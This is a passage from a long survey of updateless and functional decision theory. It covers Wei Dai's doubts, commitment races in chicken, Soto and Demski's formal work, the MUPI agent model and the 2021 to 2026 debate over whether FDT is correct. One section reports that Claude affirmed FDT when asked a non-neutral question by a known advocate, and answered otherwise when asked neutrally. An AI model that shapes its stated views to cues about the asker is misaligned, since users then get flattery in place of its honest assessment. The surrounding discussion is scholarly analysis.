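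Dai remained sceptical because, in Dai's experience, a philosophical approach can seem close to a final solution and then produce new problems. There was some reason for caution about Kosoy's theory, which seemed to have a strange implication for human values. One of the ways out that Kosoy listed was to accept that experiences worse than death do not matter or do not exist. Kosoy disliked this option but had not ruled it out. Dai also thought it would be unsatisfying if an agent's starting beliefs turned out to be arbitrary. Kosoy replied that no set of starting beliefs is uniquely correct, because each suits some universes better than others. Dai acknowledged that this kind of scepticism had once backfired spectacularly, when Dai paid little attention to a message from Satoshi Nakamoto, the inventor of Bitcoin.

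### People who cannot read their own code

A UDT agent knows its own source code and has its inputs as strings of symbols, so whether its choice is linked to another program's is a well-defined mathematical question, even if a hard one. People have neither their source code nor a precise record of their inputs, and Dai asked how they should reason about such links.

One reader thought that people treat their decisions as linked all the time, without any source code. They tell each other to vote because democracy would fail if nobody did, or not to litter because everyone would live in rubbish if everyone did. Someone who knows how they and others came to be the way they are can, with some probability, detect a link between their decisions.

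It is harder to say how strongly your decision is linked to other people's. Suppose you are one of a candidate's million supporters. If 1% of them are deciding whether to vote in the same way as you are, your decision accounts for 10,000 votes, which may well make voting worthwhile. If nobody else's reasoning is close enough to yours, it accounts for one. People's ordinary sense of fairness does not tell them which case is closer to the truth, and UDT requires that figure. MacAskill's predictor who looks only at nationality raises the same difficulty. Kosoy speculated that people may have something like unconscious access to their source code, in the form of an intuition about which minds count as "you", or that a future version of the theory might allow an agent to be uncertain about its own code.

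### Conditionals or counterfactuals

The last problem on Dai's list, which Demski had hoped to settle, is how to define logical conditionals and logical counterfactuals, and whether a logical decision theory that uses them makes reasonable decisions. In Troll Bridge, for example, an agent that uses conditionals stays off the bridge, while one that uses independent counterfactuals can cross.

Dai and Yudkowsky had disagreed about this for years. Dai pointed out that UDT in its original form was evidential, while Yudkowsky leaned towards causal counterfactuals. In a remark posted by Rob Bensinger, one of the FDT paper's authors recalled that Dai did not endorse FDT's reliance on graphs resembling causal graphs. Dai wanted an approach in which an agent conditions on its action using probabilities for mathematical statements. As this author remembered it, that was one reason Dai declined to be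 listed as a co-author. The author had tried to keep the paper's formalisation general enough to include Dai's approach, though the paper did not emphasise it.

Wei Dai, who invented UDT, never fully supported FDT on counterfactuals, even when both theories were new. He did not go on to defend the evidential side, and later said he was confused and did not know what to think.

### Whether UDT was still an advance

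Some readers accepted the list but rejected the conclusion Dai drew from it. One said that UDT was a clear advance despite the many puzzles it opened up, because the intuition behind it is more satisfying than CDT or EDT, even if it is hard to formalise. Most of the list is compatible with this view, since a theory can have open problems and still be better than its rivals, and CDT avoids several of the seven only by giving up on cooperation. The mixed-population problem is harder to reconcile with it, because that problem raises the question of whether UDT is better at all.

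Another reader wondered whether any single decision theory could be best for every agent in every universe, and took the length of the debate as evidence that none could. A third reader, reviewing the post some time later, recalled not making much of it at first. After working on particular problems, mostly about trade between agents that cannot communicate, the reviewer came to think it true and important that decision theory is "very confusing and messed up". The reviewer was not sure that Dai's specific examples had aged well.

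In a later discussion of why academic philosophers had shown so little interest in UDT, Dai said that people on LessWrong had been excited by the theory at first, and then noticed more and more difficulties that had no clear fix. Dai had expected at least some philosophers to do the same.

A commenter who knew the academic literature answered that philosophers already had similar ideas. McClennen's theory of resolute choice, from 1990, lets an agent stick to the plan it preferred at the start, and Meacham's cohesive decision theory, from 2010, is close to an updateless version of CDT or EDT. Dai agreed about Meacham's theory but said it lacks the other half of UDT, which treats a choice as the output of an algorithm. The commenter thought most philosophers did not share the intuitions behind UDT and that Dai might be wrong about what the open problems are. Dai was trying to keep an open mind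 about that. When asked why nobody had written UDT up rigorously, Dai said nobody had found a rigorous formulation without serious open problems, and called UDT a relatively promising direction to explore "rather than a good decision theory per se".

### Following UDT and building it into AI

From 2024 on, Dai was more explicit about not being committed to UDT. One commenter assumed that Dai endorsed it and asked why Dai's future self would honour a commitment to UDT once it was no longer in that self's interest. Dai replied, "I actually no longer fully endorse UDT." It still seemed better to Dai than any other specific approach, but Dai thought someone might find a replacement. Dai said that a future self who followed something like UDT would do so because they had concluded it was right, not because of an earlier commitment.

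The commenter rejected UDT because they cared only about the real world, a reason that has nothing to do with selfishness. An altruist can refuse Omega's request because the $100 could help someone who exists. Dai found this position puzzling. If you care only about the real world, your later self shares your goals and knows more about which world is real, so it is strange that you would ever want to overrule that self's decision. Dai took this wish as a sign that something had gone wrong, but the commenter thought a difference in incentives fully explained it. In Parfit's hitchhiker, you benefit in the desert if the driver predicts that you will pay, but once you reach the cash machine, you benefit from not paying.

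A person can also put off deciding whether to become updateless. A comment on *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* describes someone who is reluctant to do so now because it may not be a good idea. They resolve that if they ever solve the philosophical problems and conclude that updatelessness is correct, they will become updateless with respect to what they believe today, not what they believe by then. This lets them act on today's probabilities later without committing now to a theory that may be wrong, but only if their later self carries out the resolution.

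Dai's views about AI were firmer, though at first they seem to conflict. In the discussion about academic philosophy, Dai thought the question of whether a person should pay in counterfactual mugging was an interesting puzzle without a definitive answer, but was more certain that people should build AIs that pay. Dai's doubts about paying came largely from indexical values, which people seem to have but which are probably irrelevant or undesirable in an AI. Yet in the exchange about commitments, Dai opposed building AIs that would use UDT until they decided to stop, which they would never do if UDT is reflectively consistent.

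These statements are compatible if an AI can pay Omega without being bound to UDT for good. Dai objected to making the theory permanent. Reflective consistency had been one of UDT's main attractions, but if the theory is mistaken, the same property prevents the agent from correcting the mistake. In 2025 Dai wrote that the strongest conclusion of careful philosophy so far was that people are still very far from knowing the right decision theory and values, and that the most important thing for now was to preserve the ability to act on the answer later.

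## Formal work on updatelessness and self-prediction, 2023 to 2026

From 2023, researchers tried again to write down the exact rules that UDT and FDT lacked. Some worked on logical updatelessness and encountered the problem of the race to commit, which Dai had listed among UDT's open problems. Others described an agent that is uncertain which program it is, so it can consider other actions without supposing anything impossible.

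### Commitment races

The game of chicken shows how a commitment race starts. In Kosoy's version, each driver gets 2 if both swerve and −10 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 4. Suppose Alice throws her steering wheel out of the window in front of Bob. Bob's best reply is to swerve, so Alice gets 4. Bob could have done the same to her, so each gains by committing first. If both commit at once, they crash.

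Thinking about the other driver can put Alice at a disadvantage. If she works out that Bob will go straight, her best reply is to swerve. If Bob can predict that she will reason this way, he has good reason to go straight. She would have done better to commit to going straight before thinking about him, and the same reasoning applies to Bob.

Programs that predict each other don't need steering wheels. A logically updateless agent keeps to its early policy whatever it later works out about its opponent, so it is in effect committed from the start. This moves the race into logical time, where the advantage goes to the agent that settles its policy after less reasoning. Let p be Alice's early probability that Bob will predict her policy and make the best reply to it, and suppose that otherwise he goes straight regardless. She can compare two policies:

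always go straight: 4p − 10(1 − p) = 14p − 10

work out what Bob will do and make the best reply: 1

The second policy is worth 1 in either case, because a Bob who foresees it goes straight. Alice therefore commits to going straight if p is above 11/14, or about 79%. At p = 0.8, she expects 1.2 from committing. If Bob runs a different program but is equally optimistic about her, he commits too, and they crash. Either could have discovered the other's commitment by thinking longer, but neither policy would use that discovery.

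*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) explains that no unconditional promise by one player leads to mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but cooperation can be stable if each player promises to cooperate on condition that the other does too. But promises that depend on other promises can form an endless chain, and conditional promises require the players to reveal their strategies or source code.

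Even players who can read each other's code may fail to coordinate. One well-known program for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates if the other player's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If two players submit versions that differ by a single character, both defect. Most research on such games studies equilibria, in which each program is a best reply to the other. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) instead studies players who fail to reach an equilibrium, and allows them to be wrong about which programs their opponents will submit.

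### Soto and Demski's attempt

In 2023 Martín Soto worked with Demski on formalising logical updatelessness with logical inductors. In their model, many participants, similar to the traders in a logical inductor, together optimise a data structure that the agent uses to make decisions. One of their conditions for a solution was that the agent should never need to make commitments, that is, it should always act as it would if it could bind itself in advance.

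One commenter asked why a decision theory should have to meet this condition. In sophisticated choice, a standard theory in philosophy, an agent predicts what it will later want to do and plans around it. In counterfactual mugging, this agent foresees that it will refuse to pay, so it never departs from its plan. Dai replied that the agent would still turn itself into one that pays, if it could, before hearing how the coin landed. The commenter agreed that sophisticated choice might undermine itself in this way, but still asked why needing commitments is a defect.

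The work did not produce a satisfactory theory. In "Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems", Soto described the obstacle as a trade-off. An agent has to decide, for every piece of information it might learn, whether to let its later actions depend on that information. Doing so lets the agent respond well to its circumstances, but other agents may exploit this, as Bob does when he foresees that Alice will swerve. An agent that ignores the information is harder to exploit but may be stuck with a foolish policy. The agent has to decide before it has done the thinking that would help it decide well. A separate procedure for choosing which information to use doesn't help, because that procedure must also either depend on the information or ignore it.

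No rule resolves the trade-off for every set of beliefs, so the agent's policy depends on its starting prior. In the game above, Alice commits if p is 0.8 but not if p is 0.75. Two agents with different priors can choose policies that clash. An updateless agent with a bad prior also keeps judging its policies by that prior.

People face the same difficulty if they try to be updateless. A person might resolve to do whatever they would have committed to beforehand, given their present intelligence. In another discussion, a commenter asked which parts of the person's present knowledge this includes. If they keep the knowledge that threats are common, they may commit to giving in, and others will then bully them, but if they set aside too much, they may commit to something they later see was stupid.

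Yudkowsky objected to describing updateless agents as afraid to learn. In his view, updatelessness protects an agent from being harmed by information, because the agent responds to what it learns as its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed that updateless agents can learn, and said the post had exaggerated for lay readers. But the past self still has to choose those responses using some prior, so Yudkowsky's point does not remove the trade-off.

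Soto also took Yudkowsky to believe that superintelligent agents would be clever enough to avoid commitment races, and replied that some tasks get harder as the players get better. Improving a Go program makes it more likely to beat a human, but no more likely to beat a copy of itself. Smarter agents would find better ways to coordinate, but also better ways to trick each other into accepting a smaller share.

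### Ways around the trade-off

One reader proposed designing a decision theory so that no information can harm it. Alice's program would first try to agree with Bob's on a fair outcome. If that failed, it would make sure Bob got slightly less than his fair share, so he had no reason to hold out.

Suppose Alice thinks they should use a shared coin toss to decide who swerves, which gives each of them 2.5 on average. If Bob has committed to going straight, Alice goes straight with probability r. Bob then expects 4(1 − r) − 10r = 4 − 14r. With r = 0.11 he expects 2.46, less than the coin toss would have given him. Alice expects 1 − 11r = −0.21, when she could have had 1 by always swerving.

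This deters Bob if he chooses his policy after considering hers. If he committed without thinking about her, she takes the loss without deterring him. The programs also need compatible ideas of fairness, as the reader acknowledged. Soto thought only a completely updateless agent could be sure that information would never harm it, but such an agent again depends on its prior. Soto allowed that many ways of reasoning about other agents might be safe in practice.

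Another reader wanted agents to ignore their observations when choosing a policy but to use everything they had calculated. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking, and it can still cooperate in the more realistic Newcomb-like cases. In counterfactual mugging with a digit of π, it refuses to pay once it has calculated the digit. The reader accepted this loss and suggested the agent could sometimes avoid it by making a commitment or building another agent.

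Soto doubted that a sharp line separates calculation from observation, citing the philosopher W. V. Quine. The reader saw no problem for an agent with a defined input channel, since whatever arrives through it is an observation and the rest is calculation. Soto was more worried that other agents would not give up the advantages of ignoring calculations, and that an agent would have to choose its commitments before it had thought much. The reader's proposal is clearer than most, but it gives up reflective consistency, because an agent that has not yet calculated the digit would want to replace itself with one that pays.

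Open-minded updatelessness is a compromise in which an agent revises its prior when it becomes aware of possibilities it had not thought of. Soto sees it as a way to explore which partial commitments are likely to do more good than harm, not as a way to remove the trade-off.

Other researchers asked whether CDT could reach updateless verdicts by changing only the agent's beliefs about which copy it is, including whether it might be Omega's simulation. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) proves that in one simple decision problem, CDT cannot recommend the best advance policy under any theory of such beliefs that meets certain conditions. The paper also drops one of these conditions and finds problems in which CDT permits every policy that gives each action a nonzero probability, although some of these policies have higher expected value than others.

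In 2024 MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, and its agent foundations team left the institute. Researchers elsewhere continued the formal work.

### An agent that predicts its own actions

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google, proposed a framework called MUPI in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. They start from AIXI, the model of an ideal reward-seeking agent mentioned earlier. AIXI is uncertain about its environment but treats its own choices as coming from outside that environment. A MUPI agent is uncertain about a whole universe, meaning a program that generates both the agent's actions and its observations.

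Let λ be one of these universes, h the history so far, a the agent's next action and e what it observes afterwards. The agent gives each universe a weight w, and ρ is the average of the universes' predictions according to these weights. The agent updates the weights twice in each round:

after acting: w(λ | h, a) = w(λ | h) × λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h)

after observing: w(λ | h, a, e) = w(λ | h, a) × λ(e | h, a) / ρ(e | h, a)

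The second step is ordinary Bayesian learning, but the first makes the agent's own action count as evidence about which universe it is in. If the agent cooperates, it gives more weight to universes in which it is a cooperator, and these may also contain similar agents that cooperate. When choosing, it predicts what it would observe after each possible action, taking this evidence into account, and follows the plan with the highest expected reward.

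This avoids FDT's impossible supposition. A MUPI agent does not know which policy it is running, so it can consider another action by shifting weight to universes in which it takes that action. Each of these universes is a consistent program. Taylor's policy-dependent source code had a similar aim, but she had no rule for choosing which other program the robot would be running. In MUPI, the prior weights provide that rule.

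### How copies learn to cooperate

Meulemans and colleagues illustrate this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma between two identical agents that do not know they are identical. The payoffs are the same as in the earlier example with two copies. Each agent cares only about the current round. It assigns probability α to the other player being an exact copy of itself, and otherwise assumes that the other's policy is drawn independently from the same prior.

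In the first round, cooperating is better if α is above one half. With a lower α, both agents defect, but the matching moves are evidence that they are copies. Let m be the prior probability that a policy defects in every round so far when its opponent does the same. A pair of copies produces this history with probability m, and two independent players produce it with probability m². The probability that the other player is a copy is therefore

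α / (α + (1 − α)m)

The agent cooperates once this probability is above one half. Suppose α is 10% and m halves in each of the first four rounds. After three rounds of mutual defection the probability is 47%, and after four it is 64%, so both agents defect four times and cooperate from then on. If α is too low compared with the prior probability of a policy that always defects, they never cooperate.

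Meulemans and colleagues also prove that an agent's predictions almost surely converge to the truth if its prior gives the true universe, including the agent itself, a probability above zero. They show that when such agents play a repeated game and can see every move, they approach a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent does what is best according to its own beliefs and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs.

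It is hard to give an agent a prior that includes itself. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Wyeth and Hutter, examines a version of AIXI that predicts its own actions along with its observations. The agent's behaviour is too complex to appear among the programs it considers, and it fails to learn some sequences. MUPI avoids this with a predictor that can reason consistently about programs that consult the same predictor. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such a predictor exists, but it is an idealisation, not a practical algorithm.

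### Whether this is EDT

Meulemans and colleagues call MUPI a form of evidential decision theory. They say it captures some of FDT's central intuitions without logical counterfactuals, which they consider not yet well defined. The claim holds for the prisoner's dilemma between copies. But the agent conditions on everything it has observed, so it gives EDT's answers where FDT relies on updatelessness. In one-off versions of the problems, it refuses to pay in Parfit's hitchhiker and pays in XOR blackmail.

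The smoking lesion separates the theories too. MUPI measures how similar a policy π is to its environment ν by

log [ w(π and ν together) / (w(π) × w(ν)) ]

This measure is zero if the prior treats the two as independent. It makes precise something FDT left vague, but Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that a prior can link a policy to an environment that has nothing functionally in common with it. If the prior links smoking to cancer through a lesion, a MUPI agent abstains from smoking, as an EDT agent does, whereas an FDT agent smokes.

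MUPI also has trouble with actions the agent is certain not to take. The agent starts by giving every action a probability above zero, but as it learns, the probability of some actions can approach zero. To define what would follow from those actions, Meulemans and colleagues use a sequence of slightly uncertain beliefs that approach certainty. The answer depends on which sequence they choose. Suppose two copies always cooperate. If the remaining probability is on both defecting, defecting would yield 1, so the agent prefers to cooperate and get 2. If it is on the agent defecting alone, defecting would yield 3, so the agent prefers to defect. In the limit, both sequences agree with everything that actually happens.

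Meulemans and colleagues also define an equilibrium in which all agents judge such cases in the same way. It requires a probability distribution over the universes that count as possible alternatives. This distribution plays the same role as FDT's graph, and it still has to come from nature or a designer.

They argue that simplicity should guide the choice, since a universe with two identical agents takes only about half as long to describe as one with two different agents. They prove that a prior favouring short programs always links agents to their environments to some degree, which is a better reason for expecting such links than FDT's supporters had offered. The proof does not establish how strong the link is in a particular case, such as MacAskill's predictor who looks only at nationality.

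Another of their results makes it harder to tell from an agent's behavior whether it reasons evidentially or causally. A more conventional agent learns about its environment only from observations. If it gives probability α to an environment that copies its moves, it can come to cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma because it thinks its cooperation causes the other player's. This belief is false, but nothing the agent observes contradicts it.

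Researchers have also continued to develop causal accounts. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) represents a decision problem as a set of equations and intervenes on the agent's act, much as Pearl's method does on a graph. It states a consistency condition, under which setting a variable to the value it would have had anyway changes nothing else. Given the equations, this approach provides an exact rule for causal counterfactuals, but it doesn't explain what else changes when a program's output changes.

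*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) is part of the research on incomplete models that Kosoy defended against Dai. According to the paper, CDT and EDT agents both misrepresent the causal structure of Newcomb's problem.

### Whether Troll Bridge returns

The Troll Bridge proof does not apply directly to a MUPI agent, because the agent does not choose by searching for proofs about its own actions. But the agent can still avoid a safe bridge for a similar reason. Suppose it has never crossed and is almost certain that it never will. It calculates the expected value of crossing using only the universes in which it does cross, however little weight they have in total. If the bridge explodes in 60% of those universes by weight, crossing has an expected value of 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −2, so the agent stays away and never learns that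 the bridge is safe.

Meulemans and colleagues describe a trap in which an agent takes any departure from its usual policy as evidence that it lives in a bad universe. They prove that for any environment and any fixed set of deterministic policies, there are beliefs under which every agent has no reason to change its policy and never sees evidence against those beliefs. Demski had used his exception selves to raise a similar objection to Taylor's proposal, although his robot was drawn to a bad action because the action seemed to be evidence of a better world.

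The Troll Bridge proof traps every agent that follows the rules it describes, whereas a MUPI agent is trapped only if it has the wrong prior. An agent with a better prior may cross because it values the information it would gain. Meulemans and colleagues suggest more active exploration for agents that would otherwise stay trapped, but note that random exploration can be dangerous. Random exploration would not help with Demski's troll, which also punishes random crossings.

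## The public argument over whether functional decision theory is correct, 2021 to 2026

People have publicly called FDT correct or crazy without deciding which version of the theory they mean, a choice they would have to make to write down an exact rule for an agent. Even the researchers closest to the theory use its name in different ways.

### What the name covers

In 2021 Rob Bensinger published *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a conversation between MIRI researchers and two philosophers at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation. One of the philosophers, Joe Carlsmith, says he had been treating FDT as "updateless CDT". On this reading, an agent chooses a whole policy based on its prior beliefs, and uses counterfactuals to work out what would happen under each policy.

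Abram Demski replied that FDT was an umbrella term for MIRI-style theories, whether or not they were updateless. Bensinger thought this was too broad. As he remembered it, Yudkowsky and Soares wanted the name to imply updatelessness but to leave open whether the agent uses counterfactuals or conditional probabilities. Their paper used counterfactuals because they thought philosophers would find that version easier to follow, but it didn't make clear that the version with conditional probabilities also counted as FDT.

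| Reading of "FDT" | Updateless? | Counterfactuals or conditional probabilities? |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's, before the conversation | Yes | Counterfactuals |
| Bensinger's | Yes | Either |
| Demski's | Either | Either |

The claim that FDT is correct is weaker on Bensinger's reading than on Carlsmith's, and weaker still on Demski's. Carlsmith's reading implies that Dai's original UDT is wrong, because that theory is evidential, but Bensinger's doesn't. On Demski's reading, someone can accept FDT and still refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging, as an agent following Yudkowsky's older timeless decision theory does. Demski had sometimes thought that updatelessness was doomed and that agents would need some other reason to pay.

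The MIRI researchers agreed that an agent should identify with its algorithm and choose as if it controlled every agent that sufficiently resembles it. The philosopher Nick Beckstead asked what "sufficiently" meant, and how to estimate how many votes his own decision to vote was worth. Demski said he would look at how strongly other people's decisions correlate with yours after you set aside some of what you know, which he admitted was ad hoc. He thought a decision to vote was usually worth close to one vote, because very few people vote for reasons like these.

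Demski also denied that EDT and CDT disagree about the smoking lesion, one of the 2017 paper's main cases against EDT. The usual argument for this is the tickle defence. Someone with the lesion can feel the urge to smoke, and once they know about the urge, smoking gives them no further evidence about the lesion. The probability of cancer is then the same whether they smoke or not, so EDT recommends smoking for the extra $1,000.

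Scott Garrabrant partly held that updateless EDT, applied to one's algorithm, is correct for an ideal reasoner, but that an agent that wrongly assumes it is ideal can cause a catastrophe. Someone can therefore think both that FDT is correct in Bensinger's sense and that the best theory for ideal agents is a kind of EDT.

### Confidence and expertise in 2023

In 2023 the blogger omnizoid, also known as Bentham's Bulldog, published a post arguing that Yudkowsky is frequently, confidently and egregiously wrong. FDT was one of three main examples, along with Yudkowsky's views on animal consciousness and on philosophical zombies, imaginary beings that are physically identical to people but not conscious. Yudkowsky replied in the comments, defending his argument about zombies and a claim about the brain's energy efficiency. He declined to answer the rest in detail, objecting that the blogger had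 made personal attacks before supporting them, so he did not say how sure he was of FDT. In their paper on FDT, he and Soares had claimed only that it may be the correct theory.

A commenter with a doctorate in philosophy agreed that Yudkowsky was far too confident about all three subjects but thought the post was unfair to FDT. Schwarz had been willing to see a revised version of the 2017 paper published in a philosophy journal, which the commenter considered a rare achievement for people with no formal training in philosophy. The *Journal of Philosophy* had also published *Cheating Death in Damascus*, and the commenter thought this showed that FDT was much better than the work of cranks.

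Heighn, a LessWrong user who defends FDT, then exchanged several posts with omnizoid. In the last, *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, omnizoid identifies what may be their central disagreement. Heighn thinks "What should I do here?" and "What kind of agent should I want to be?" are the same question, because the only way to do something is to have a decision procedure that does it.

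Omnizoid's counterexample to functional decision theory is a predictor who creates only people she expects to cut off their own legs. Existing without legs is worse than existing with them but better than not existing. Heighn says you should cut off your legs, because your decision procedure also runs in the predictor's head while she is deciding whether to create you. Omnizoid answers that you already exist, and nothing you do can change that. Their disagreement depends on the distinction between a criterion of rightness and a decision procedure, which omnizoid accepts and Heighn rejects.

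Heighn and Omnizoid also disagreed about what FDT recommends. In MacAskill's example, someone checks a person for S, a physical condition that makes people tend to take one box, and puts the money in the opaque box if she finds it. Heighn said the person's choice and the money were merely correlated, with no subjunctive dependence between them. Omnizoid said there was dependence, because she looks at the person's brain to find out what the person will do. A reader agreed with Heighn, since S influences the person's decision but does not result from it. Still, Heighn and Omnizoid had argued about the theory at length and could not agree on whether subjunctive dependence, its central relation, was present, and the 2017 paper gives no general test they could have used.

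Omnizoid called FDT "crazy", meaning that almost anyone who considered it long enough without bias would give it up. Part of his evidence was that he knew of no academic decision theorist who accepted it. Readers replied that very few people study these questions professionally, and asked which experts he had consulted and what their arguments were. By 2026 he had named one academic supporter, Ben Levinstein, who wrote *Cheating Death in Damascus* with Soares, but then corrected himself because Levinstein does not accept the theory. Another reader answered that a significant number of accomplished philosophers now work at AI companies and independent research organisations, and that many of them accept some form of FDT.

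### Whether capable agents would adopt it

In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), Anthony DiGiovanni disputes several common arguments for expecting advanced AIs to reason in ways that make them cooperate. DiGiovanni is sympathetic to taking one box in Newcomb's problem, but thinks people are too sure that AIs will cooperate in this way.

One argument for FDT is that agents need something like it to cooperate by reading each other's source code. DiGiovanni points out that an agent following causal decision theory can submit a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. The other program reads this code and responds to it, which is ordinary causation.

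Another argument for functional decision theory is that situations like Newcomb's problem are very common, because people constantly reveal how they make decisions. Soares gives the example of a job applicant who should resolve to be bold in an interview, since people who know they will be bold have a confident manner. DiGiovanni replies that making the resolution causes the confident manner, so causal decision theory recommends it too. DiGiovanni adds that if a shy applicant has made no such resolution, one bold act will not change the impression they have already given. A commenter answers that trying to become a certain kind of person is not the same as being one.

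DiGiovanni also doubts that agents following logical decision theories will outcompete others. If a commitment leads others to treat an agent better, an agent following causal decision theory has reason to make it. The theories differ when it is too late to commit. Suppose an agent faces counterfactual mugging once, had no chance to commit beforehand, and will never be in a similar situation again. Paying would cost it $100 and gain it nothing, so competition would favour agents that refuse. Some reinforcement learning algorithms also learn to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

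One reader thought that causal agents who keep making such commitments have in effect adopted a logical decision theory, and so would no longer have trouble bargaining. DiGiovanni replied that agents following logical theories have the same trouble, because two of them may model a negotiation differently. One agent's decision to make a fair demand therefore does not ensure that the other will make one. An agent could assume that it does only if it knew that their whole ways of reasoning were closely linked, and sharing a decision theory is not enough to link them that closely.

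This argument weakens the popular case for FDT, which relies on the claim that its followers win. It does not show that FDT is false, because it is about which agents will prosper. DiGiovanni later argued that nobody can choose a decision theory just by asking which one performs best, because the theories have different standards for better performance under uncertainty.

### "But it is correct"

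In *Claude's Constitutional Structure* (January 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes about the constitution in which the AI company Anthropic sets out the values and behaviour it wants its model Claude to have. He regrets that the constitution never discusses FDT. He writes that the theory "has open problems within it, but it is correct", and that its rivals are wrong. He considers the arguments against FDT quite poor, and thinks that calling it correct and its rivals wrong is no more controversial than endorsing virtue ethics.

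Mowshowitz thinks FDT matters to Anthropic's constitution for Claude because the constitution is partly a negotiation with Claude and later models. These models can observe how Anthropic behaves, so he thinks Anthropic should visibly follow a decision procedure that gives them reason to cooperate.

A reader on LessWrong suspected that Mowshowitz was mistaking a description of what a correct theory must contain for a finished theory. As the reader understood MIRI's position, the right theory is probably a logical decision theory, and FDT is one formalisation that handles many cases well but has known faults. The reader thought it could be dangerous to tell Claude to follow FDT specifically, and better to tell it what a good theory should achieve. Another comment raised the question of whether MUPI, which avoids logical counterfactuals, might count as a successful formalisation.

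In the correction, the reader assumes that "FDT" names one formalisation. If it names a family, as Bensinger said, it isn't odd to call it correct while admitting that nobody has an exact version. But Mowshowitz also says that the rival theories are wrong. Since one version of EDT belongs to FDT on Bensinger's reading, Mowshowitz's claim must be about EDT and CDT as philosophers usually state them.

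Mowshowitz had also reported that Claude, when asked, affirms that FDT is clearly correct. A reader asked Claude Opus 4.5 about this, and it said it did not hold that view, though the reader admitted the question had hinted at a "no". In his next post, Mowshowitz acknowledged that his own question had not been neutral, since Claude had information about who he was. When people ask neutrally, Claude answers that it is not obvious which decision theory is correct. He still thought Claude usually gives the right answer in cases where he considers FDT right and EDT or CDT wrong.

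### Can probabilities fill the gap?

Later in 2026, Bentham's Bulldog returned to the subject with *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*. He argues that FDT is too underspecified to recommend anything, and that the recommendations its supporters attribute to it are often absurd. Much of the essay restates MacAskill's and Schwarz's objections, including Bomb, but he also examines what happens if one uses ordinary probabilities to supply what FDT leaves unspecified.

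The obvious way to repair FDT is to suppose that you learn your algorithm's output and then ask what else you would expect, but this turns FDT into updateless EDT. In the smoking lesion problem, learning that your algorithm returns "smoke" makes the lesion more likely, so you abstain, which is the choice FDT's supporters criticize EDT for recommending.

One could instead count only what your output tells you about the outputs of other algorithms. A lesion is not an algorithm, so smoking is permissible again. But suppose the lesion itself is harmless, and a computer program checks for it and damages your health if you have it. Smoking is now evidence about another algorithm's output, so by this rule you should abstain. Bentham's Bulldog concludes that FDT needs a measure of dependence between algorithms that does not reduce to correlation, and he doubts that one exists.

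This is a serious problem for anyone who wants FDT to differ from updateless EDT. It is less serious on Bensinger's reading, which allows conditional probabilities. Demski and Garrabrant could use the tickle defence to deny that the repaired theory tells people to abstain.

Bentham's Bulldog also describes a prisoner's dilemma against someone who has been psychologically identical to you until now and who defects. He stipulates that your decision is not based on theirs. If you defect too, you seem to be running the same algorithm, so under FDT you should cooperate. But if you cooperate, your algorithms differ, so you should defect. He asks what you have most reason to do given all the facts, including ones you don't know.

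A reader tried to show that an agent can sometimes prove, without measuring any correlation, that another agent's choice depends on its own. In the example, you are in a red room and your twin is in a blue one. Your twin runs the same program as you, but written in a programming language that swaps capital and small letters.

1. Assume that your program cooperates in your situation, and consider the full record of that computation.
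2. Swap "red" and "blue" throughout the record. The result is still a valid computation, so your program also cooperates in the blue room.
3. Translating a program between the two languages never changes its behaviour, so your twin cooperates.
4. By the same steps, if your program defects, so does your twin. The only possible outcomes are mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so you cooperate.

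The proof works as long as the program treats the two colours alike, but it does not cover a twin who reasons slightly differently, the case Bentham's Bulldog asks about. If the agent can already prove that it will defect, it can also derive anything from the assumption that it cooperates, as in the five-and-ten problem.

Other readers argued that there are facts about which computations a physical system runs. One recommended an account by the philosopher David Chalmers, in which a system runs a computation only if its internal parts, as well as its inputs and outputs, match the computation's structure. Some pointed out that causal theories also have gaps, since Lewis relied on judgements about which possible world is closest and Pearl never fully explained what an intervention is.

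### Commitments to one's past self

In July 2026 Elias Schmied proposed a way for people who find FDT's verdicts absurd to accept them in practice. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* starts from a point both sides accept. If a blackmailer threatens only people he predicts will pay, and you can bind yourself in advance to refuse, you should do so.

Schmied suggests making one general commitment now, to always do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Someone who keeps it pays the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker. In Schmied's version of Bomb, the safe box covers the chooser's living room in glitter, and someone who has made the commitment takes the other box and burns to death. They do this out of loyalty to their past self, who preferred a tiny risk of death to hours of cleaning, and they need not think it is the rational choice.

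Schmied acknowledges that the proposal replaces only the updateless part of FDT. To decide what to commit to when dealing with a similar but not identical agent, you still need to know how that agent's behaviour depends on yours. The proposal also shares the difficulty with logical updatelessness, since someone still has to decide how much mathematics your past self knew. Schmied leaves such details for later research.

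A commitment you make today cannot affect predictions someone made about you yesterday, and son-of-CDT has the same limitation. Schmied thinks this hardly matters for people, because no one has predicted people's earlier selves in enough detail to tell whether they would adopt FDT or only make the general commitment.

One reader was reluctant to give up the word "rational" because nobody had ruled out a more elegant account of rationality. Another thought that the best algorithm to have does not always produce the rational act, much as the best moral rules can forbid the act with the best consequences. Schmied disagreed and, like FDT's and UDT's supporters, held that the seemingly irrational act is correct, but thought they did not properly explain why. *Decision theory and metaphysics*, which introduces Schmied's essays on the subject, describes commitment theory as the starting point of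 an argument that ends by defending the metaphysics FDT requires.

### What FDT assumes about reality

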